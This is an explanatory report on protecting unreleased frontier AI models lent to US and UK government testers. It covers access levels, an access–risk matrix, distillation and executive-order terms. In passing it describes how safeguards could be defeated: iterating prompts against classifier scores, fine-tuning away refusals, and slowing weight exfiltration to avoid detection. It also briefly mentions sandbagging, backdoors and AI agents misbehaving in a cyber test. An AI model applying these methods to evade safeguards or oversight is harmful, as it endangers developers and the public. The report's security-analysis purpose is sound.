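# Securing unreleased AI models that are shared with government testers

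## What is pre-deployment government testing, and why does it raise a security problem?

In pre-deployment government testing, an AI company lets a government body examine a new model before the public can use it. The main testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both mainly look for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons. Companies take part voluntarily and often give the testers a version with weak or no protections against misuse.

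The models shared with testers are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A developer trains a model by using software to adjust a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful answers. The weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for in training, and they are stored in files that can be copied like any other. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the leading American companies closely guard the weights of their best models. Their customers send text to a model that stays on the company's computers and get text back.

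Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters that screen what users type and the model's answers. These safeguards are useful only while the developer controls the model. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing.

### Why governments test, and why they want the safeguards off

Large AI companies test their own models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's review of its first year of work, makes the case for outside testing as well. Outside testers have no product to sell, they may find attacks that the developer missed, and their results give a government some warning of what is coming. Governments also know things that companies mostly do not. A tester judging whether a model's advice would bring someone closer to a working chemical weapon needs to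 know where real attempts go wrong and who is making them, and much of that information is secret. The institute considered the science of testing too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

Some tests are automated. A computer asks the model hundreds of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Other tests give the model tools and a goal and have it work as an agent. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. Experts in a field such as biology may also spend days probing a model by hand. The most laborious studies compare people who have the model with people who have only older tools, such as internet search, to see whether the model changes what they can do. AISI planned to begin with automated tests, which take a few days, and to move on to one or two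 weeks of manual work, or several weeks of expert probing, if the first results looked worrying.

Safeguards make it harder to test what a model can do. If a tester asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen and the model refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguard but not whether the model knows the answer. That knowledge matters because safeguards fail. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes April 2024 tests of publicly available models in which even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a refusal, worked.

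Testers use jailbreaks to get past a model's safeguards, but finding one takes time, which is short in the weeks before a release. They also learn little from a failed attempt, since a more patient attacker might succeed. So the AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful only" version, without the training to refuse, alongside the version that the company plans to release. It also wants to be able to turn safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen task. With both versions, testers can estimate the danger and how much the safeguards reduce it.

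American practice is similar. NIST said in a May 5, 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Good testing therefore requires the version of a model that a company would least want to lose control of.

### The two institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on February 14, 2025. The department had one AI researcher in June 2023. AISI says more than 30 technical researchers had joined by May 2024.

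The American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order on AI. It was housed in NIST, a Commerce Department agency that has traditionally worked on measurement and technical standards. The institute became CAISI on June 3, 2025, the date of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), and was given the new role of industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, carried a statement that welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, people expected the center to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. The center nevertheless continued testing.

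The second change came in the fall of 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses the new name. British officials were using it by October 12, in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Most of what officials and journalists have written about the testing still refers to CAISI, so the older name is still more convenient.

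Under either name, the center leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behavior. A March presentation by NIST (2026) also listed "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" among the center's focus areas. Part of the center's job is therefore to keep foreign states away from American models, but its testing gives those states another place to look for them.

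Its leadership has also been unstable. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job of director after four days. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was temporary from the start, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

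### How the agreements came about

Pre-deployment government testing dates back to the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration. A smaller group of 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to work together on safety evaluations. Within months AISI had tested a frontier model before its release, as the British finance minister disclosed in the budget of early 2024. In April 2024 the UK and US governments signed a memorandum on coordinating their institutes' testing.

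The first American agreements with companies followed on August 29, 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

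On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said in its release that day that the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the center's new instructions. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The new agreements affect security because they support testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from across the government to take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback.

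By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, the latest total it has announced. That total may include tests of models already on the market, since the agreements also cover those and NIST did not count them separately, but NIST said it included state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. The work has also spread beyond weapons and hacking. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, AISI drew on such tests to warn that AI agents are getting harder to monitor.

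This testing depends on developers' consent. AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri described AISI's access as having come under threat. In the United States, NIST still describes participation as voluntary, although Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lets the government designate particular models for early review. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

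### Where the security problem comes from

Before government testing begins, a developer might keep a finished but unannounced model on its own servers, where only a limited group of employees can use it and the company's security staff can watch every account. Once testing starts, a government researcher gets an account, and a government computer sends the model thousands of automated questions and stores the replies. A chemist working with the agency for a week needs to see some of those replies, and a colleague at another agency asks for the results. Even if the weights never leave the developer's servers, there are now more people, machines, accounts and connections through which an attacker could reach the model or learn about it. Security specialists call the total of these the attack surface, and the developer does not control the part that testing adds.

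How much the attack surface grows depends on the kind of test, and the tests a government learns most from usually expand it the most. A short run of automated questions may need one account and one machine for a few days. Weeks of expert probing involve more people, and testing the model as an agent requires a whole practice network for it to work in.

The weights would be the most valuable thing for a hostile state to steal, because the developer cannot recall a copy and the thief can run it in private, study it and train it further. One rough measure of the theft's value is the time it saves. The AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, two recent Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A thief with an unreleased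 model would gain at least the current four to seven months, plus however long the company had been holding the model back. That head start is shorter than it was, but a hostile state could still do a great deal of damage in a few months with a strong hacking tool that nobody else has.

A spy who can't get the model's weights might instead try to use the version with reduced safeguards, and a stolen password could be enough to do that. This access is easier to end than possession of stolen weights because the developer can close the account. But the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced, such as a working attack on a piece of software or an answer that the public version would have refused to give.

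The third target is the material on the testers' own computers. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that evaluators "work with extremely sensitive information", including methods for drawing out harmful abilities and removing safeguards. If a thief stole a report explaining how to defeat the protections of a model due out next month, they could use the method through an ordinary customer account on release day, unless the developer had fixed the flaw by then. The same files may show what a government knows about weapons and about the people trying to build them. The institute also notes that its work might lead to AI systems that pose higher risks than the originals and need protection to match.

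Governments also have secrets to keep from the companies. AISI does not want a developer to learn its full test methods, and it has suggested that companies guarantee not to log what its testers do. This protects the integrity of the tests, but it would also leave the developer with very little evidence to examine if someone else were using a tester's account.

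## What access do testers get, and what could be stolen through it?

A thief who takes over a tester's account can do whatever the tester could do with it. The simplest accounts use an application programming interface (API), which sends prompts to the developer's computers and returns the model's answers. Other arrangements let the tester watch how the safeguards react, retrain a copy of the model or examine its internal workings. CAISI and AISI are publicly known to have had several kinds of access, none of which included the weights, but much less is public about classified tests.

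### From queries to a copy of the model

Both institutes have at least been able to send prompts to unreleased models. They jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a "limited period of pre-deployment access". AISI later tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user. An institute that tests one model may not get access to the next. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that AISI had not seen that model before its release.

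An intruder with an ordinary testing account could learn what a new model can do before the developer announces it, and could use the model for their own tasks. But the model's refusals and filters would still be on, so the intruder would need a jailbreak to use it for anything dangerous.

A model with reduced safeguards is more valuable to a thief, and both institutes have had access to such models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave them versions ranging from "completely unprotected" to fully protected, as well as helpful-only variants. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the company gave AISI helpful-only variants and switched off some other protections during the tests. AISI still had this kind of access in 2026. Its *Incident Report* on AI agents that misbehaved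 during a cyber test that July explains that the institute, as a trusted partner, can disable developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI has confirmed that AISI tested its models with those filters disabled.

An intruder with this kind of account could ask for help with a cyberattack and get it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example with a dishonest evaluator instead of an intruder. Some of the usual safeguards may also be off. OpenAI disabled its system for banning accounts while AISI was testing, and that system matters a great deal on the public product. By the end of the project, AISI thought that anyone developing a jailbreak there that worked on every kind of request would trigger many warnings and probably lose the account. An intruder using AISI's account would not have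 faced that ban. OpenAI may have monitored the account in some other way, but its description of the project does not mention it.

Testers have also seen signals that developers hide from the public. Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a second model that scores how harmful each message looks and blocks those above some threshold. Members of the public learn only whether a message got through, but Anthropic gave both institutes the scores. An attacker with the scores can automatically reword a blocked request over and over, keeping each change that lowers its score.

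OpenAI similarly gave AISI the chain of thought, or written-out reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. Neither company listed the tested model's raw reasoning among the things it shared.

Along with model access, Anthropic provided details of how its safeguards fit together, a record of known vulnerabilities, and content rules that included specific prohibited requests. OpenAI shared prototypes of safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI has acknowledged receiving "non-public tooling and safeguard details" in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Information stolen from these documents would remain useful until the developer changed its defenses, which might be long after the model's release.

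AISI has asked for fine-tuning access, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned it in their 2025 accounts. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have offered fine-tuning on custom data in the past. The tester uploads a set of examples, the developer's computers adjust a copy of the model to match them, and the tester sends prompts to the altered copy. The weights never leave the developer. Even so, a thief using a tester's account could upload examples of a model cooperating with harmful requests and get access to a copy that no longer refuses. The thief would lose access to this copy when they lost the account, but could keep any training examples the testers had written and use them to strip the safeguards from other models.

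Researchers call fine-tuning "grey-box" access because the tester can adjust or see some of the model's internals. Showing the tester the probabilities behind each answer is another form of grey-box access. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it scores every token in its vocabulary before picking each one. These scores can be converted into probabilities, and the logarithms of those probabilities are called log-probabilities.

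Log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, a design detail that companies keep secret. In a typical model, the last step multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a fixed table to produce the scores, of which there may be 100,000 or more. The width is *d*. However many prompts an attacker sends, the lists of scores can vary in only *d* independent directions, so an attacker who collects more than *d* lists can count those directions and learn the width. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used log-probabilities to recover details of this kind, though an attacker would need much more than the width to make a working copy.

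White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt), and the gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the result). Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) cited a Financial Times report that British officials were negotiating to examine the internal operations of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that developers feared leaks and cyberattacks. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* reported that the talks touched on sharing weights, which an Anthropic spokesperson said would have "significant security implications".

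The companies appear to have withheld white-box access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model, although they relied on public information and could have missed a secret arrangement. If a developer gives a tester the weights, an intruder on the tester's machine can copy them. If the tester instead works with the model's internals through an API, the intruder gets activations and gradients, which make it easier to reverse-engineer parts of the model.

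A government could also run a copy of a model on its own hardware. One American laboratory already does, though not for CAISI's tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2025), announced in August that the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models on a classified network. The laboratory had planned Venado as a shared resource for researchers at three national laboratories. A model can only run on a machine that has its weights, so Venado shows that a leading developer will put weights on a government computer under some conditions, but not that CAISI has received an unreleased model this way.

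Classified testing could create pressure to give testers a copy of the model. The agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 support such testing, and section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. Officials with secret test questions may not want to send them to a company's ordinary servers. They could instead use a model in a secure data center that the developer runs, or ask for a copy. NIST didn't say in its announcement which option it meant. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so the most likely person to steal a copy from one is someone who works there.

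### Why testers want more than queries

Charnock and colleagues sort testers' access into three levels. They did this because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining "appropriate". Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much background information they get, and how long they have.

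At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can send prompts to the model, to helpful-only variants and to versions saved at different points in training. They can see the model's chain of thought and turn filters on and off. The developer tells them which topics it left out of the training data and whether any of its own test results conflict with theirs. They get at least 20 business days for the evaluation. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the classifiers' responses and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. At AL3, evaluators can also examine activations and gradients, read the developer's full internal reports and see a breakdown of the training data. They get more than 20 business days.

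Under this scheme, the institutes' known access is mostly AL1, with some parts of AL2, such as the classifier scores. They have sometimes had less time than AL1 requires. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though its work on OpenAI's safeguards that year lasted months.

The argument for giving testers deeper access is that shallow testing produces false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability that the model has. Nobody can try every possible prompt, and results depend heavily on how skillfully the testers ask. Rare behavior is especially easy to miss. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, a tester who collects 10,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can write out the dangerous answer, look up how likely the model is to choose each token in turn, and multiply. This gives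 the probability of the whole answer even if the model never produces it during testing, but it only works for answers the tester thought to write down.

Fine-tuning helps testers tell whether a model that does badly on a test lacks the ability or isn't showing it. The model may not show an ability because its training taught it not to, or because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. If its score jumps after a little training on similar tasks, the ability was probably there already. Researchers have also used white-box methods to alter a model's activations directly, which brought out harmful behavior that no prompt had revealed. A backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger, may be nearly impossible to find without access to the model's internals.

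More time and information also reduce both missed problems and false alarms, because testers can repeat an odd result to see whether it was a fluke. Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can fully replace another. An evaluator with full documentation but only black-box access would still struggle to find a backdoor, and one with deep access for only three days would not have time to use that access.

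The argument that deeper access improves testing is strong, although the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public, because nobody had tried them on closed models. The security argument is weaker. Charnock and colleagues write that AL2 is "unlikely to pose significant security risks", yet elsewhere in the same paper they say that grey-box access brings "more significant security risks" than black-box access. They expect technical controls and legal agreements to deal with most of the danger and consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely. They may be right about evaluators, but legal agreements do not bind a foreign intelligence service that has broken into an honest evaluator's computer.

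The levels also indicate little about the risk of misuse, though depth of access is a fair guide to the risk that someone copies the model. Helpful-only variants, for example, belong to AL1, the shallowest level, but a criminal or a hostile state might well prefer one to a safeguarded model with visible activations. Judging how a thief could misuse a model requires looking at the kinds of attack.

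### The Access–Risk Matrix

The most detailed public attempt to link types of access to risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank. It sets out seven categories of risk and rates how much each type of access contributes to them.

The RUSI team uses "model theft" to mean getting a working copy of a model, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a developer's training methods to build something similar. Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, whereas a jailbreak or safety bypass leaves the model unchanged and usually lasts only for a session. Accidental exposure covers mistakes such as leaving a storage folder open. Credential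 compromise is the theft of a tester's password or access key. Access persistence means that someone exploits an account that still works after the test has ended. The team treats "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

Few of their examples involve testers, as they acknowledge, and some fit poorly. For model manipulation they cite WormGPT, a tool for criminals, but its creator fine-tuned a model whose weights were already public and didn't need to abuse privileged access. Their example of credential compromise is closer to the problem here, because attackers stole access that companies had given to an outside supplier. In August 2025, the attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to take large volumes of those companies' data.

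A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps the attacker but is not the main mechanism, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. The main ratings for five kinds of access are below, with a dash where the team gave none.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
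|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

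Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous access overall, because an adversary could tamper with how the model behaves. They regard queries and test results as the least dangerous. Queries and test results make up most of the access CAISI and AISI are known to have, so the matrix is reassuring about theft of the weights. It is less reassuring about the jailbreaks that queries make possible and the test results that someone might expose by accident. According to NIST, more than ten agencies had joined the TRAINS Taskforce by May 2026, so many people may see the results of an American test.

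The danger from changing a model's internals depends on which copy the tester can change. If the developer gives testers a separate copy for fine-tuning and later deletes it, a backdoor planted there never reaches the public. The high rating makes sense for a tester whose changes could end up in the released model, but there is no public evidence that either institute has had that kind of access.

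Hurel and colleagues' severity ratings, as they define them, measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. They rate queries "high" for jailbreaks and "medium" for theft, even though a stolen frontier model would be a far greater loss than most jailbreaks. They also have no separate row for helpful-only models. Users of these models don't need a jailbreak, so the "medium" rating for using queries for weaponisation may be too low for much of what government testers do.

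The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues describe as "merely indicative". They are based on three online workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individuals, involving 39 experts in all. Google, which supported the project, has an obvious interest in how much access outsiders get to its models, although the paper argues for making access secure and does not argue for less of it. The larger limitation is that the team considered only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement. It lists state-sponsored attackers among the main threats in every category except accidental exposure, but it did not design the ratings for a government institute. The team also largely set aside harm from the model's own misbehavior, which caused AISI's incident in July 2026.

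### How much data a thief would have to move

The matrix doesn't show whether anyone would notice a theft, which depends partly on how long copying the model takes. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would be a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

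If the testers have saved ten million tokens of transcripts, at about four bytes per token of English text, the transcripts take up about 40 megabytes, and the same connection can carry them in about three seconds. A password or access key is short enough to write on a scrap of paper.

A 22-hour transfer gives defenders a chance to stop the theft. A terabyte leaving a research network is unusual, and security staff who notice it can cut the connection before the file is complete. Part of a file of weights is much less useful than all of it. But at ten gigabits per second, a speed that large data centers easily exceed, the same theft takes about 13 minutes, so whoever holds the weights has to limit how fast data can leave. A thief might instead send only one megabit per second to avoid attention. The copy would then take about three months, using up much of the four-to-seven-month head start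 that an unreleased model offers.

Stealing transcripts doesn't give that kind of warning, because forty megabytes is the size of a few photographs or a long slide presentation, and staff at a research institute send files like that all day. AISI's security monitoring did catch data leaving a test system in July 2026, but that data went through Tor, an anonymity network that tends to attract suspicion. A thief who used an ordinary encrypted web connection would be harder to spot. A thief with a stolen access key may not cause any suspicious transfer, because their prompts would look like the tester's.

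Some stolen findings stay useful longer than others. In 2025, CAISI developed an attack on ChatGPT Agent that succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, so a thief would have had little time to use the attack. A government's list of the points at which weapons projects tend to fail would stay useful for years, because no software update can make it useless to a thief.

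### Distillation

Companies can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer writes or collects many prompts, sends them to a stronger model, and trains its own model, usually a smaller one, to produce the same replies. If the replies include the stronger model's reasoning, the weaker model can learn from the steps as well as the answers. Log-probabilities are even more useful because they show how the stronger model ranked the words it did not choose.

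Distillation is legitimate and widespread, as Paganini (2026) points out in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of this in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

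On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), which also reported the extraction figure. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, according to CyberScoop. The advisory also listed which model each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

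Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model and needs nothing more from the developer. A distilled model, by contrast, picks up from the stronger model only what appeared in its answers, and the company training it still has to supply a capable model to start from. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last, because developers are getting better at detecting and blocking large distillation campaigns.

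Government testing adds little to this problem. The ten million tokens in the example above are at most half a percent of the billions that the agencies described. Even if the six companies had split just two billion tokens equally, each would have had more than 30 times as many as the testers. Testers also mostly ask about hacking, biology and chemistry, while a company that wants a good general-purpose model needs examples of programming, mathematics, writing and much else. And it is easier for a foreign company to buy ordinary accounts, or get them under false names, than to break into a government institute.

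The exception is material that no ordinary account can provide, such as the answers of an unreleased or helpful-only model. A hostile state that wanted a specialized hacking model might learn more from a few thousand stolen solutions to hard cyber exercises than from a far larger number of everyday conversations. It could also use a tester's key to send its own prompts until the key stopped working, and collect much more than the testers ever had. Hurel and colleagues rated queries "medium" for model theft because of distillation, which seems about right for a key with no limit on its use. A limit on the number of prompts would make the key much less useful for distillation, but it would hardly affect someone who needs only one working attack.

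## What do the agreements and rules say about protecting the model?

Governments have published very little about how their testers must protect a company's model. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lists the kinds of protection that should apply during early review, but the White House has kept the detailed framework secret. The public knows about CAISI's agreements with companies mainly from announcements, which focus on the purpose of the testing. European Union law is more explicit about the duties of officials who examine a model, but it mostly applies to models already on the market.

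### The agreements with companies

CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, cover models both before and after release, and now allow some testing in classified environments. People who do classified work need a security clearance and a reason to see the material, and they have to use approved rooms and networks. These precautions would also protect an unreleased model on a classified network. But NIST has not announced how much of the testing happens on such networks. A chemist testing the model from an ordinary office computer would be working under whatever terms the company had negotiated.

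A company lending out its best model would want those terms to specify where testers may store transcripts, when they must delete them, what background checks their staff and contractors must have passed, and how soon they must report a break-in. NIST's announcements do not cover these points, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreements do. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The terms may still be strict, because both companies have a lot to lose and can afford good lawyers.

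The British government won't list the models it is testing. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give a "running commentary", citing "commercial and security sensitivities", but said AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

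There is a reasonable security case for this refusal, because a spy who knows that AISI has a particular unreleased model this month also knows whose accounts to attack, and when. Developers often mention AISI's tests when they release a model, but by then the testers' access may have ended. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI was getting pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Naming the companies reveals less than naming the models and dates, since a competent spy would already have guessed the companies.

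### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign a very similar draft because he worried it would stifle innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

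A shorter review gives a thief less time to reach the model through the government, but it also gives the testers less time to test it. A review that used all 30 days would barely meet the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set.

The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, although Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to have a meaningful part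 in the reviews because of its expertise.

A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies while the model is still in development. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The text that the White House issued puts this review before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The developer and the government together choose these partners, which are outside organizations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The order sets no limit on the time between sharing the model with partners and releasing it publicly, so people outside the company could be using an unreleased model for much longer than 30 days.

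Some of those people may work for organizations with weak security. A separate part of the order directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organizations need help finding flaws in their systems, but a community bank is unlikely to protect an account with access to a model as well as the NSA.

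The order makes the government's own access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It doesn't define any of them. In ordinary contracts, confidentiality and nondisclosure terms limit what testers may publish and whom they may tell. Cybersecurity terms cover computers and networks, while insider-risk terms cover staff, for example through background checks and monitoring. Intellectual-property terms protect the developer's ownership of the model and its trade secrets.

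Limits on use matter more than usual here because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work and might want to keep using a model that turned out to be very good at hacking. A strict term would restrict the agency to testing the model. The order doesn't say whether the government has to delete its records after a review or tell the developer about a breach, though the framework could cover both under confidentiality or cybersecurity.

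The order also leaves open whether the government gets a copy of the model, since "access" could mean an account on the developer's servers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini read the order as placing "a pre-release copy of a frontier model in federal government hands", which is one possible reading. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that officials would decide on the safeguards for weights and trade secrets when they put the order into practice.

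Section 3 rules out using the order to create a mandatory license, permit or preclearance for new models. A developer who distrusts the government's security can therefore refuse to take part, which should give the developer some bargaining power over the terms. (The order itself gives companies no rights they could enforce in court if the government broke those terms.)

Refusing may be difficult. That same June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described this as part of the government's existing work with AI companies on their releases. Developers who saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to argue for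 long about access logs. The commentary on Mondaq warned that taking part might become close to mandatory because companies that stayed out could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The answers could help a thief build a similar model. The order relies on existing budgets, and the service said it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

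A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order could help with security. It directs the defense and energy secretaries and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. But it also calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and each new group of users gives an attacker more accounts to target.

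### The unpublished August framework

The order left the security terms to a framework due by August 1. Officials went through the finished text with companies on August 4 but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A month later, even people who had attended were relying largely on memory.

Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. In *Scoop*, Axios' account of the August meetings, they said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, whose weights are public. The reported security terms are brief. Companies or officials would store the models in "high-security environments" and keep detailed logs of who used them. Axios also reported that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited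 from accessing models".

Axios did not say whose employees it meant. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, tentatively took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would reduce the number of people inside the company who could steal or misuse the model during the review, but it would not protect against a careless or dishonest government tester. If Axios meant government employees, the rule would limit the attack surface that testing adds. The published accounts don't settle the matter, and the framework might restrict both groups.

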